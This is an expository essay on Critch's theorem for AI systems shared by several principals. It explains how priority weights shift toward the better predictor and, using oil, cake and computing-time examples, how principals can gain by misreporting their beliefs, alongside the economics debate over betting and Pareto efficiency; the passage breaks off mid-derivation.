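# Overstating confidence when an AI gives more weight to the principal who predicts better

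## How a shared AI comes to favour the better predictor

A shared AI is a single system that acts on behalf of two or more people or organisations, called its principals. They might be a couple with one household robot, an office team with one software assistant, or two governments that would rather build a powerful system together than race to build two. Principals usually want different things, and often they also expect different things to happen. In 2017 Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the University of California, Berkeley, proved that if principals with different expectations choose a policy that none of them could improve on without making another worse off, the AI must, as its observations come in, give more weight to the wishes of whoever predicted those observations better.

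The AI has to learn somehow what each principal believes, and a principal who knows that good predictions earn influence may do better by misreporting his or her beliefs. Whether misreporting helps, and in which direction, depends on exactly how the AI converts beliefs into influence.

### Principals, priors and policies

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) models an AI that acts over a fixed number of steps, receiving an observation and taking an action at each one. A policy specifies, for every possible history, the probability of each action the AI could take next. Each principal has a utility function, which assigns a number to every course the world might take, and a model of the environment, which covers how the world responds to the AI's actions and what the AI's sensors will register. A principal's prior is the set of probabilities that their model gives to the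 AI's future observations before the AI has observed anything.

A principal values a policy by its expected utility, calculated with that principal's own prior. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a tidier version of the argument in Critch's first paper, defines a policy as Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, each judging by their own actual beliefs. Critch's first paper uses a slightly weaker definition, which rules a policy out only if some alternative is better for everybody. The two definitions can differ only where one principal has no weight. Neither uses the true probabilities, so whether a policy is Pareto-optimal doesn't depend on which principal is right.

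Pareto-optimality is a weak requirement in one respect, since a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other meets it. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch explained that he still wants it because it helps negotiations succeed. If a plan misses an improvement for one party that would not hurt the other, it is more likely to give that party less than it could get alone, and the party then needlessly rejects the deal.

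### Harsanyi's fixed sum

The classical way to act for several people at once comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that if the individuals and the planner all maximise expected utility, and the planner respects their unanimous preferences, the planner must be maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) still treats this as the founding result on combining preferences under risk. For two principals the sum is

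$$w_1U_1 + w_2U_2,$$

with weights that the parties settle once, by bargaining or otherwise, and never touch again.

Harsanyi's theorem concerns known probabilities that everybody shares, as Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. When the principals disagree about probabilities, the planner has no single distribution with which to calculate the expected sum of their utilities. According to the same paper, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) found that, under a mild Pareto condition, a planner cannot average people's utilities and their probabilities together and remain an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) describes such impossibility results as well known, and follows Mongin's advice to pool the opinions first and the preferences afterwards.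 If a shared AI does this, its policy will generally miss improvements that both principals would have welcomed, each judging by their own beliefs and preferences.

### Critch's theorem

Critch's way round the difficulty begins with a fact about mixing. The AI can draw a random number at the outset and follow one policy with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$, for good. Each principal's expected utility then mixes in the same proportion. Plot every policy as a point whose coordinates are the two principals' expected utilities, and the points fill a convex polygon. Every point on its outer edge, the edge where one principal can gain only if the other loses, is the furthest point in some direction, and a direction is just a pair of weights. Hence Critch's Lemma 3: a policy $\pi$ is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some non-negative weights that add up to one, it maximises

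$$w_1E_1[U_1;\pi] + w_2E_2[U_2;\pi].$$

It looks like Harsanyi's sum. The difference is in the subscripts on the expectations: $E_1$ uses the first principal's beliefs and $E_2$ the second's.

Critch then combines the two problems into one by imagining a coin that lands on 1 with probability $w_1$ and on 2 with probability $w_2$. If it lands on 1, the world behaves as the first principal believes and the AI is scored by that principal's utility; if it lands on 2, both the world and the scoring follow the second principal. The AI never sees the coin. Its expected score in this imaginary game equals the sum above, so the Pareto-optimal policies are the best policies for a single, ordinary decision problem. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the AI has one belief and one utility function only in an enlarged world that includes the coin, which ties each principal's utility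 to that principal's beliefs.

What remains is Bayes' rule. A player who does not see the coin can still learn about it, because the two versions of the world make different observations likely. After the AI has seen $o$, the probability that the coin landed on $i$ is proportional to $w_iP_i(o)$, where $P_i(o)$ is the probability that principal $i$'s prior gave to $o$. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give the proof in this form, which is the shortest. The best action $a$ after $o$ therefore maximises

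$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1\mid o,a] + w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2\mid o,a].$$

This result is Critch's Theorem 8. With a longer history, $P_i(o)$ is the probability that principal $i$ assigned to the whole sequence of observations, given the AI's actions. The product $w_iP_i(o)$ is the principal's priority weight at that moment, which is how much that principal's expected utility counts in the AI's choice.

So the AI uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what an action will do for that principal, and it shifts priority towards whoever gave the observations the higher probability. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it has this form for some starting weights. The AI need not track the weights explicitly, as long as it behaves as though it did. If the principals share the same beliefs, $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are equal, the factor cancels, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

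Critch told Filan that the theorem is "just linear algebra" and that the only special thing was bothering to think about it. Economists had been close to it for a decade. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation of consumption, discount factors and beliefs alone determine which consumers survive in the long run and whose consumption dwindles to nothing. In the version of their model in QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, the planner's weight on each consumer changes exactly as a Bayesian's confidence in that consumer's beliefs would. Critch extended the idea to a machine that acts and observes step by step, with any utility functions.

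### Why it amounts to a bet

In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Ann and Bill have one dollar each. Ann thinks the probability is 2/3 that oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel in a year's time, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. Both care only about how many dollars they expect to get. Suppose they hand their two dollars to an AI that will divide the money after seeing the oil price, and that the AI starts by giving them equal weight.

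| The AI observes | Ann's prior | Bill's prior | Ann's priority weight | Bill's priority weight | Who gets the two dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price above 100 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | Ann |
| Price 100 or below | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | Bill |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | |

The arrangement is a bet on the oil price, with the AI holding the stakes. If the price is high, the AI gives a dollar for Ann twice the weight of a dollar for Bill, so she gets both dollars; if it is low, he gets both. Before the price is known, each sees a 2/3 chance of getting both dollars and so expects 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 dollars, which each prefers to keeping one dollar for certain.

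When the sum of money is fixed, the AI has no reason to arrange the bet. If its weights are equal, every way of dividing the money scores the same once the price is known, and if they are unequal, one person gets everything whatever the price. An AI with equal weights could still arrange the bet by chance if it broke ties in the right way, but Critch's example, in which two people disagree about the colour of a cake, rules this out.

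Neither Ann nor Bill has any other interest in oil, so its price matters to the AI's decision only because they disagree about it. Critch and Russell make the same point with a wager on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, which makes his birth year matter to the person holding the money. In a long-running system, every observation settles a small bet of this kind, and the results accumulate.

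One serious objection to calling this an improvement is that Ann and Bill cannot both be right. Gilboa and his co-authors argue that unanimous approval counts for less when it rests entirely on incompatible beliefs. They propose a stricter test, under which a change must also look good to everyone on some single belief that all could hold, and the oil bet fails it. Critch concedes much of this. In the interview he called his result descriptive rather than normative, and worried that people might agree to such a rule in good faith and then lose badly because they were mistaken. The objection gives principals a reason to hesitate before insisting on Pareto-optimality, but it does not affect the theorem, and principals who do insist will still get weights that shift.

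### A fixed budget of priority

An AI cannot look inside its principals' heads. In practice it would work from a reported prior, which is whatever prior a principal states to it, true or not. Write $Q_i(o)$ for the probability that principal $i$ reports for observation $o$. The principal's priority weight after $o$ is then $w_iQ_i(o)$. Probabilities over all the possible observations add up to one, so

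$$\sum_o w_iQ_i(o) = w_i.$$

A principal's report divides a fixed amount of priority among possible futures, so giving more to one future means giving less to another. The bottom row of the table shows this for Ann and Bill, who each have one half to divide.

The limit also holds for a principal's share of priority (their weight divided by the sum of everyone's weights). If the others' reports stay the same, a principal can raise their share after $o$ only by raising their reported probability for $o$, and they cannot do this for every $o$ at once. For example, Ann must report more than 1/3 for a high price to win the money at a high price, and more than 2/3 for a low price to win it at a low price. Those probabilities would sum to more than 1, so no report gets her the money in both cases.

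Critch's rule changes each principal's priority in the same way that a market of Kelly bettors changes each bettor's wealth. A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that when everyone in a market bets this way and an event occurs, a bettor who had wealth $w_i$ and gave the event probability $p_i$ ends up with $w_ip_i/p_m$, where $p_m$ is the average belief weighted by wealth.

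A principal's probabilities must add up to 1, but the principal can choose how to divide that total among possible observations. The same probability brings a larger share of priority when the other principal reports a lower one. Suppose two principals have equal starting weights, and one reports a probability of 0.1 for some observation. If the other reports 0.9, the first gets a tenth of the priority after that observation (0.1 out of 1.0). If the other reports only 0.02, the first gets five sixths (0.1 out of 0.12). A larger share may also be worth nothing. If Ann reported 0.9 for a high price instead of 2/3, her share after a high price would rise from 67% to 73%, but she would still get two dollars.

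### Common knowledge and honest reports

Critch's theorem assumes that the principals have common knowledge of one another's beliefs: each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows it, and so on. It includes no stage at which they report those beliefs. Both 2017 papers call the common-knowledge assumption critical. If Bob's forecast differs from Alice's because he has seen something she has not, she ought to learn from it, and their disagreement should shrink before anyone settles on a policy. The theorem applies to the disagreement that remains. A footnote relaxes the assumption slightly, requiring only a persistent disagreement that the AI cannot mediate.

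Critch doubts that real people have common knowledge of each other's priors. He told Filan that two people who have argued all afternoon may still be using a word like "distress" in different senses, and so may be wrong about what they disagree on. The assumption matters for honesty because a false report would fool nobody if everyone already knew everyone's prior. Without that common knowledge, the AI has only the principals' word for what they believe. Gilboa and his co-authors expect that in many applications utilities will be effectively observable but beliefs will not, which makes beliefs the natural thing to lie about.

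Critch ordered six open problems from easiest to hardest and put incentive compatibility fifth. A method of learning the principals' beliefs and utilities is incentive compatible if it gives them reason to state both honestly. His examples of dishonesty include a principal who exaggerates how well she could do without a deal, to get a higher starting weight, and one who misstates her beliefs to exaggerate how much the AI's decisions affect her. The fixed budget does not limit the second lie, which concerns the effects of actions, because the budget covers only forecasts of what the AI will observe. MIRI, Critch's institute, said in its announcement, *New paper*, that a method should either reward honest statements or withstand attempts to game it. Critch and Russell's list of future work, from later the same year, no longer includes the problem.

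In the NeurIPS reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one reviewer wrote that, under the theorem, principals have an interest in supplying a model that fits reality, and that this "eliminates the problem of cheating". Another reviewer objected that the mechanism relies on beliefs that people may be unwilling or unable to state precisely.

A small change to the oil example shows that the first reviewer was too hopeful. Suppose the two dollars are a gift to Ann and Bill jointly, so neither has a dollar to fall back on, and Bill puts the probability of a high price at 0.8. Ann still believes 2/3. If both are honest, Bill gets the money at a high price (0.4 against 0.33) and Ann gets it at a low one (0.17 against 0.1), which she values at 1/3 × 2 = 0.67 dollars. If she reports 0.85 instead, she gets the money at a high price and Bill gets it at a low one, so by her true beliefs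 she expects 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 dollars. She has doubled her expected payoff by overstatement, meaning a report further from even odds than her true belief. The outcome is also no longer Pareto-optimal by their true beliefs, because both would prefer that Ann give Bill two thirds of a dollar at a high price in return for his two dollars at a low one.

Few researchers have studied this kind of lie. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) identifies only two kinds of earlier study on manipulation among people who persistently disagree. The first assumes that people want the group's belief to be close to their own, and leaves out any decision the group will make with it. The second allows people to misstate their preferences as well as their beliefs. Neither fits principals who share an AI and whose utilities are known, because a principal who gives a false forecast does so to gain a larger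 say in what the AI does.

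## Two people, one cake and a disputed colour

Ann and Bill valued a second dollar as much as a first, so their oil bet cost them nothing in expectation. Critch's own example uses something people would rather share. Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to find a cake, and it can give all of it to Alice, all of it to Bob, or half to each. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, so the second half adds only 10. They agree that there will be a cake but disagree about how it will look to the robot's sensors. Alice thinks it is 90% likely to appear with a red tint and 10% likely to appear green, and Bob thinks the opposite. The tint doesn't affect how much they value the cake.

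Critch works out only what happens when both are honest. What happens when they are not follows from his numbers by arithmetic.

### Who gets the whole cake

Suppose that after the robot has seen the tint, Alice's priority weight is $a$ and Bob's is $b$. Giving Alice the whole cake scores $30a$, splitting it scores $20a+20b$, and giving it all to Bob scores $30b$. Alice gets the whole cake if $30a>20a+20b$, which simplifies to $a>2b$. Bob gets it if $b>2a$, and otherwise the robot splits it. If one weight is exactly twice the other, the top two options tie, and we can assume that the robot splits the cake.

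If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, each one's priority is proportional to the probability he or she reported for the colour that appears. One of them therefore gets the whole cake only if their reported probability is more than twice the other's. If both report honestly, Alice has nine times Bob's priority when the colour is red, so she gets the whole cake, and Bob gets it when the colour is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from a guaranteed half. Critch proves that if the robot's weights were fixed, at least one of them would expect less than 27.

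### Alice reports even odds

Alice has far more priority on red than she needs, because nine times Bob's is no better for her than slightly over twice. She can spend the surplus on green. Suppose she reports 50% for each tint while Bob stays honest. On red she has 50 against Bob's 10 and still gets the whole cake. On green Bob has 90 against her 50, which is only 1.8 times as much, so the robot splits the cake. By her true beliefs she now expects

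$$0.9\times 30+0.1\times 20=29.$$

Bob expects 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.

This report understates Alice's confidence, because it is nearer to even odds than her true belief. Any report for red above 20% and up to 55% has the same effect. No report does better. The only better outcome than a whole cake if the colour is red and half if it is green would be a whole cake either way, and that would require her to report more than 20% for red and more than 180% for green, which is impossible.

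She gains only 2 units, while Bob loses 9. He is even worse off than if he had refused to bet and insisted on half the cake, which is worth 20 to him.

### Testing a policy that rests on false reports

The robot chose this policy using a false prior, but whether the policy is Pareto-optimal depends on the principals' true priors. By Critch's theorem, it is Pareto-optimal exactly when some pair of starting weights, combined with the true priors, would produce it. These weights can differ from the ones the principals agreed on.

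Only the ratio $R$ of Alice's weight to Bob's matters for the cake. After a tint $o$, Alice has $R\times P_A(o)/P_B(o)$ times Bob's priority, where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the true priors. This number must be at least 2 if the policy gives her the whole cake, between 1/2 and 2 if it splits the cake, and at most 1/2 if it gives everything to Bob. At exactly 1/2 or 2, the robot is indifferent between the two neighbouring choices and may make either. Each tint thus limits $R$, and the policy is Pareto-optimal if some $R$ satisfies both limits.

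Alice's true probability for red is 9 times Bob's. Since she gets the whole cake on red, $9R\ge 2$, so $R$ is at least 2/9. Her true probability for green is a ninth of Bob's. Since the robot splits the cake on green, $R/9$ lies between 1/2 and 2, so $R$ is between 4.5 and 18. Any $R$ in this range also satisfies the first limit.

The policy is therefore still Pareto-optimal, so Alice's lie takes cake from Bob without wasting any. An honest Alice would have got the same policy if she had started with between 4.5 and 18 times Bob's weight, or roughly 82% to 95% of the total, instead of the half they had agreed on.

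A larger starting weight and a lone false report have the same effect here only because the robot has just three ways to divide the cake, and each is best for a whole range of priorities. The larger weight multiplies Alice's priority by the same factor on every tint, which a lone false report can't do because her probabilities must still add up to one.

### When both misreport

Bob can also report even odds instead of his real beliefs. If both do, they have equal priority whatever the tint, so the robot always splits the cake and each expects 20. If honesty and even odds were the only choices, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. Alice expects more from reporting even odds than from honesty, both when Bob is honest (29 rather than 27) and when he isn't (20 rather than 18). The same is true for Bob, so they end up with 20 each, when they would have had 27 each if both had been honest.

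But principals can report any probability, so there might be an equilibrium (a pair of reports in which each is a best response to the other) that keeps the bet. Let $x$ be the probability that Alice reports for red and $y$ the probability that Bob reports for red. To win the whole cake on red, Alice must report more than $2y$. To keep half on green, she needs Bob's $1-y$ to be at most twice her $1-x$, so $x$ can be at most $(1+y)/2$. She can do both only if $2y < (1+y)/2$, which requires $y < 1/3$. Working through the other values of $y$ in the same way gives all her best responses.

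| Bob's report for red, $y$ | Alice's best reports for red, $x$ | She gets on red | She gets on green | She expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Above $2y$, up to $(1+y)/2$ | Whole | Half | 29 |
| From 1/3 to just under 1/2 | Above $2y$ | Whole | Nothing | 27 |
| From 1/2 to 2/3 | From $y/2$ to $(1+y)/2$ | Half | Half | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | From $y/2$ to just under $2y-1$ | Half | Whole | 21 |

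Bob's best responses are the mirror image, with red and green exchanged.

Alice and Bob can each guarantee themselves 20 by copying the other's report, because the robot always splits the cake when their reports are equal. So in equilibrium neither expects less than 20. Only two outcomes meet that condition. The robot either splits the cake on both tints, or gives it all to Alice on red and all to Bob on green.

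Suppose they settle on the second of these, the bet. Alice's report can be a best response only if Bob reports at least 1/3 for red, because otherwise she would lower hers and take half the cake on green as well. To win on red against a report of 1/3 or more, she must report more than 2/3, which leaves less than 1/3 for green. Bob then faces the case in the table's top row with the colours exchanged, so he can keep the whole cake on green and also take half on red. At least one of them therefore always wants to change their report, so the bet is never an equilibrium.

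Only the split remains, so every pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody picks a report at random, gives each of them half the cake on both tints. The third row and its mirror image show that in these equilibria Bob reports a probability of red between 1/2 and 2/3, while Alice reports one between 1/3 and 1/2, even though she is 90% sure of red.

The assumption about ties matters in one case. If an indifferent robot gave the whole cake to whoever was ahead, and Alice reported exactly 2/3 for red and Bob exactly 2/3 for green, the bet would continue at 27 each, but any error in either report would end it.

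Unlike Alice's lone lie, mutual understatement fails the test for Pareto-optimality. For a split on red, $9R$ can be at most 2, so $R$ can be at most 2/9. For a split on green, $R$ must be at least 4.5. No pair of weights meets both conditions, and both people would do better with the honest bet, judged by their true beliefs. A robot that split the cake whatever anyone reported would be strategyproof (nobody could gain by misreporting), but it would always produce this same result.

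### When overstatement pays

Alice understated because she had priority to spare. If she falls slightly short of what she needs, she does better to exaggerate.

Suppose she starts with a weight of 0.55 and Bob with 0.45. She believes red is 75% likely, and he believes it is 50% likely. If both report honestly, her priority on red is 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.4125 and his is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. Hers is 1.83 times his, which is not quite enough for her to get the whole cake, so the robot splits it. On green, her priority is 0.1375 and his is 0.225. His is 1.64 times hers, so the robot also splits the cake. Each of them gets 20 in both cases.

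To get the whole cake on red, Alice needs $0.55x>2\times 0.225$, so she has to report more than 9/11, or about 82%. Her weight on green is then below 0.1, less than half of Bob's 0.225, so Bob gets the whole cake there. Alice expects 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, and Bob expects 0.5 × 30 = 15. A slightly smaller exaggeration, such as 80% or 81%, would hurt Alice because she would get no cake on green and still only half on red.

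This time the test fails. Alice's true probability for red is 1.5 times Bob's, so a whole cake for her on red requires $1.5R\ge 2$, and $R$ must be at least 4/3. Her true probability for green is half of his, so a whole cake for him on green requires $0.5R\le 1/2$, and $R$ can be at most 1. Some other policy must therefore be better for both. Here is one: on red, give Alice everything with a chance of 40% and otherwise split the cake, and on green always split it. On red this is worth 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24 to Alice and 0.6 × 20 = 12 to Bob. By their true beliefs,

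$$\text{Alice: } 0.75\times 24+0.25\times 20=23,\qquad \text{Bob: } 0.5\times 12+0.5\times 20=16.$$

Both numbers are higher than under the lie. This policy is Pareto-optimal, with weights in the ratio 4 to 3, so Alice would need about 57% of the total weight instead of 55%. If she had bargained for that slightly larger weight and then told the truth, both she and Bob would have been better off than under her lie, provided the robot broke the resulting tie on red in the right proportion.

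The table below gives the limits on $R$ for all five policies. The first three rows use the original beliefs, and the last two use the altered ones.

| Reports | Alice and Bob expect | $R$ required by red | $R$ required by green | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 27 and 27 | At least 2/9 | At most 4.5 | Yes |
| Alice reports 50%, Bob honest | 29 and 18 | At least 2/9 | 4.5 to 18 | Yes |
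| Both report 50% | 20 and 20 | 1/18 to 2/9 | 4.5 to 18 | No |
| Altered beliefs, both honest | 20 and 20 | 1/3 to 4/3 | 1 to 4 | Yes |
| Altered beliefs, Alice above 82% | 22.5 and 15 | At least 4/3 | At most 1 | No |

### Is a lost bet a loss?

By their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each lose 7 units when both understate their confidence. When both were honest, each expected 27 units from the bet. Those expectations add up to 54, more than any division of one cake can provide. Whichever colour appears, the bet yields 30 units in total and a split yields 40. Someone with no opinion about the colour might conclude that the bet was a mistake and that Alice and Bob avoided it by lying.

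Philippe Mongin, a French economist and philosopher, named this suspicion in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015; written in 1997). He calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their backward way of life, which they would be glad to lose. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without changing that way of life. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge if the people agree, but Mongin holds that their agreement gives it no reason to.

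Critch's formal version needs only two people, two outcomes and one event. The first person prefers outcome $c$ to $c'$ and thinks the event more likely than not, while the second prefers $c'$ and thinks the event less likely than not. Both therefore favour a plan that delivers $c$ if the event happens and $c'$ if it doesn't over the reverse plan. Critch's bet is this plan with "Alice gets the cake" as $c$, "Bob gets the cake" as $c'$ and a red tint as the event.

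Mongin argues that an impartial observer needs reasons for a choice and can take them only from the people concerned. If their reasons contradict each other, the observer has no basis for choosing. But he also says the observer isn't obliged to oppose what everybody wants. So on his argument, the fact that both principals prefer the honest bet is no reason to call it better than the split, but this doesn't show that the split is better.

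Economists still use the idea. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a vote on whether to require a two-thirds majority for an amendment. Supporters and opponents all back the requirement because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters share its view. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that people can agree for conflicting reasons even when they consider the same range of probabilities reasonable, using an example of two politicians who agree on a policy.

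#### The no-betting criterion

Gilboa and colleagues turned the suspicion into a precise criterion, which the oil bet failed. Everyone affected by a change must strictly prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must be some single belief, even one that nobody holds, under which they would all still prefer it.

The second test allows deals between people who disagree, as long as the deal doesn't depend on the disagreement. Gilboa and colleagues describe Agnes, who has an idea for a company and is 90% sure it will succeed but doesn't want to risk her own million dollars. Barry puts the chance at 30%, but he can bear the risk, so he invests the million for half the profit. The deal passes the test because both would want it if they both put the chance at 90%.

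Alice and Bob's bet fails the second test. Suppose they shared a belief that red has probability $p$. Alice would expect $30p$ from the bet, which beats her 20 from a split only if $p$ is above 2/3. Bob would expect $30(1-p)$, which beats 20 only if $p$ is below 1/3. No $p$ meets both conditions. This argument never adds Alice's units to Bob's, so it holds even for a reader who doubts that 40 and 30 are meaningful totals. Gilboa and colleagues do combine payoffs across people in a theorem about the same test. They prove that a change passes exactly when it raises every weighted average of the affected people's payoffs in at least one state of the world. The equal average of Alice's and Bob's payoffs, which is half their total, is 20 from the split and 15 from the bet on either tint, so the bet doesn't raise it on any tint.

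By this standard nothing dominates the split, so Alice and Bob have lost nothing by both understating their confidence. But nothing dominates the honest bet either, because moving from the bet to the split would leave both worse off by their own beliefs, which fails the first test. Gilboa and colleagues accept that their criterion gives people no reason to start betting if they are sharing fairly, or to stop if they are already betting.

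Gilboa and colleagues compare their criterion with one by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong that goes further. It calls an arrangement inefficient if, for every belief that lies between people's actual ones, some alternative would be better for them if they shared that belief. The alternative may vary with the belief, and people need not prefer it under the beliefs they actually hold. The honest bet is inefficient in this sense. If Alice and Bob shared a belief, their probabilities would cancel out of the ratio test, and the same $R$ would have to be at least 2 on red and at most 1/2 on green. Both dishonest policies in the original example are efficient. Mutual understatement leads to a split, which needs an $R$ between 1/2 and 2 on both tints, and Alice's lone lie meets the test at an $R$ of exactly 2.

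Even someone who distrusts every bet still has to count Alice's overstatement in the altered example as waste, because it created a bet that neither she nor Bob needed. Under the better policy, she gets everything on red 40% of the time. If both gave red the same probability $p$, Alice would prefer this policy to the one her exaggeration produced whenever $p$ was below about 77%, and Bob would prefer it whenever $p$ was above about 45%. Their true beliefs, 75% and 50%, both lie between those limits. The improvement therefore also meets the stricter condition that Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, under which everybody must gain according to each person's belief in turn.

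#### The reply from consent

The finance economist Darrell Duffie defends bettors against their critics. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) considers two investors who want to trade even though they know that their only reason to do so is that they disagree. Leaving aside harm to third parties, he sees no good reason to stop them, since each consents and expects to gain. He regards both a person's probabilities and their utilities as reflections of personal taste, and he finds the Pareto criterion more persuasive than any axiom that would overrule it.

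He supports this by pointing out that choices alone can't distinguish a person with unusual beliefs from one with ordinary beliefs whose utilities depend on how things turn out. Alice, who gives red a 90% probability, behaves just like someone who gives it 50% but values a whole red cake at 54 and a whole green one at 6, because 0.9 × 30 = 0.5 × 54 and 0.1 × 30 = 0.5 × 6. If she liked red cake better and Bob liked green, nobody would object to a robot that gave her the red ones and him the green ones.

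The equivalence is sound, but it matters less here because everybody already knows the utilities. Alice values red and green cake equally, so her preference for the bet can only come from what she expects. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their case depends on how one interprets a probability. If it is only a way of representing choices, a disagreement about the colour is no different from a difference in taste, and their criterion serves no purpose. If it is a claim about the world, people can criticise it, change their minds about it and turn out to be wrong. Alice's 90% looks like a claim about the world, since she would presumably revise it if she learned more about the robot's camera, while her liking for cake would stay the same.

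Crès and Tvede (2018) give a more formal reply in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*. They imagine a regulator that approves or bans trades according to three principles. The regulator approves any trade that people with identical beliefs all want. If it approves several such trades separately, it also approves them side by side. And if it approves two unrelated trades together, it approves either one alone. Crès and Tvede prove that such a regulator must approve every trade that all the parties want, including pure bets.

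The proof adds two people to the oil bet. Cai shares Ann's beliefs and will have 2 dollars if the oil price is high but only 10 cents if it is low. Djal shares Bill's beliefs and is in the opposite position. Both dislike risk. Ann can insure Cai by taking a dollar from him if the price is high and giving him one if it is low, and Bill can insure Djal with the opposite trade. Each pair agrees about the odds, so the regulator approves both trades, first separately and then together. But all four people would finish with the same money if Ann had bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. The regulator has approved that outcome, so it must still approve what remains when Cai and Djal leave, which is the bet between Ann and Bill.

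The no-betting criterion violates the second principle. Ann gains only if a high price is more likely than not, and Bill gains only if it is less likely than not, so no single belief justifies both insurance deals. Crès and Tvede think it unreasonable to ban two harmless deals just because they happen at the same time. A critic of betting can reply that once all four people are in the same market, Cai and Djal can insure each other, and Ann and Bill can keep their safe dollars. On this view, the two deals leave Ann and Bill with opposite risks that nobody needed them to carry. The theorem shows which assumption the critic has to give up, and giving it up seems to do little harm in this example.

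Consent is most convincing when the people who consent also bear the result. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone defending individuals who knowingly bet on their own beliefs, but not a pension fund that does the same with its members' savings. Critch's examples include both kinds of principal. A couple with a household robot can reasonably bet their own cake on its colour, but two nations would be betting on behalf of citizens who may share neither government's forecast.

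## Two equal partners sharing a divisible resource

Alice could change her report from 90% to 50% and lose nothing on red because the robot could only give away the cake whole or in halves, so small changes in a report often made no difference. When an AI can divide something in any proportion, every change in a report changes somebody's share. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and share an AI that divides a day of computing time between their projects. It first observes a signal that will be red or green. As before, Alice thinks red is 90% likely, Bob thinks it is 10% likely, and neither cares about the colour for its own sake. The rest follows from Critch's theorem and one assumption about how they value computing time.

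### What a share is worth

Each person's utility is assumed to be the logarithm of their share. Doubling a share therefore always adds the same utility, so going from 10% of the day to 20% is worth as much as going from 40% to 80%. A share of zero has a utility of minus infinity, so neither person would accept any risk of getting nothing.

Such a person dislikes risk. A coin toss between 10% and 90% of the day gives 50% on average, but Alice would value it no more than a certain 30%, because the logarithm of 0.3 is halfway between the logarithms of 0.1 and 0.9. The 30% is the toss's certainty equivalent, meaning the sure share that a principal values as much as the uncertain one. If Alice gives observation $o$ a probability of $p(o)$ and gets a share $s(o)$ after it, her certainty equivalent is

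$$\exp\Big(\sum_o p(o)\ln s(o)\Big)=\prod_o s(o)^{p(o)},$$

which is a geometric mean of her possible shares. Kelly bettors maximise the geometric mean of their wealth, and *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* shows that this is the same as maximising expected logarithmic utility.

### The sharing rule

After observing $o$, the AI chooses shares $s_A$ and $s_B$ that add up to one and maximise

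$$w_Aq_A(o)\ln s_A+w_Bq_B(o)\ln s_B,$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the reported priors. Moving a minute from Bob to Alice raises the first term at a rate of $w_Aq_A(o)/s_A$ and lowers the second at a rate of $w_Bq_B(o)/s_B$. At the best division the two rates are equal, so the shares are proportional to the priority weights:

$$s_i(o)=\frac{w_iq_i(o)}{\sum_j w_jq_j(o)}.$$

Each principal's share of the computing time therefore equals their share of priority. Brown and Rogers (2010), in *Diverse Beliefs*, derive the same rule for investors with logarithmic utility who disagree about a company's future dividends. The rule holds whether the investors trade in a market or a central planner allocates the dividends.

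If Alice and Bob are honest, Alice gets 90% of the day on red and 10% on green, and Bob gets the rest. Alice's share is worth $0.9^{0.9}\times0.1^{0.1}=0.722$ of a day by her beliefs, and Bob's share is worth the same by his. Without a bet, each would get half the day whatever the colour.

### The best report against an honest partner

Alice wants to choose the report $q$ that maximises her expected logarithm, given what Bob reports. If she raises $q(o)$ slightly, the logarithm of her share after $o$ rises at a rate of $(1-s(o))/q(o)$. She expects $o$ with probability $p(o)$, so the change is worth $p(o)(1-s(o))/q(o)$ to her. Her reported probabilities must add up to one, so she should keep moving probability from observations where this value is low to ones where it is high, until it is the same everywhere. Her best response is therefore

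$$q(o)\ \propto\ p(o)\,\big(1-s(o)\big).$$

She reports her true belief multiplied by the share that she does not get, then scales the results to add up to one.

The reason is that extra priority raises Alice's share least where she already has the most priority. If she has nine times Bob's priority, doubling hers raises her share from 90% to just under 95%. If she has a ninth of his, doubling hers raises her share from 10% to 18%. When both are honest, a little extra probability is worth nine times as much to Alice on green as on red.

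To find her best report against an honest Bob, let $x$ be the probability she reports for red. Bob gets $0.1/(x+0.1)$ of the day on red and $0.9/(1.9-x)$ on green. Putting these into the formula gives

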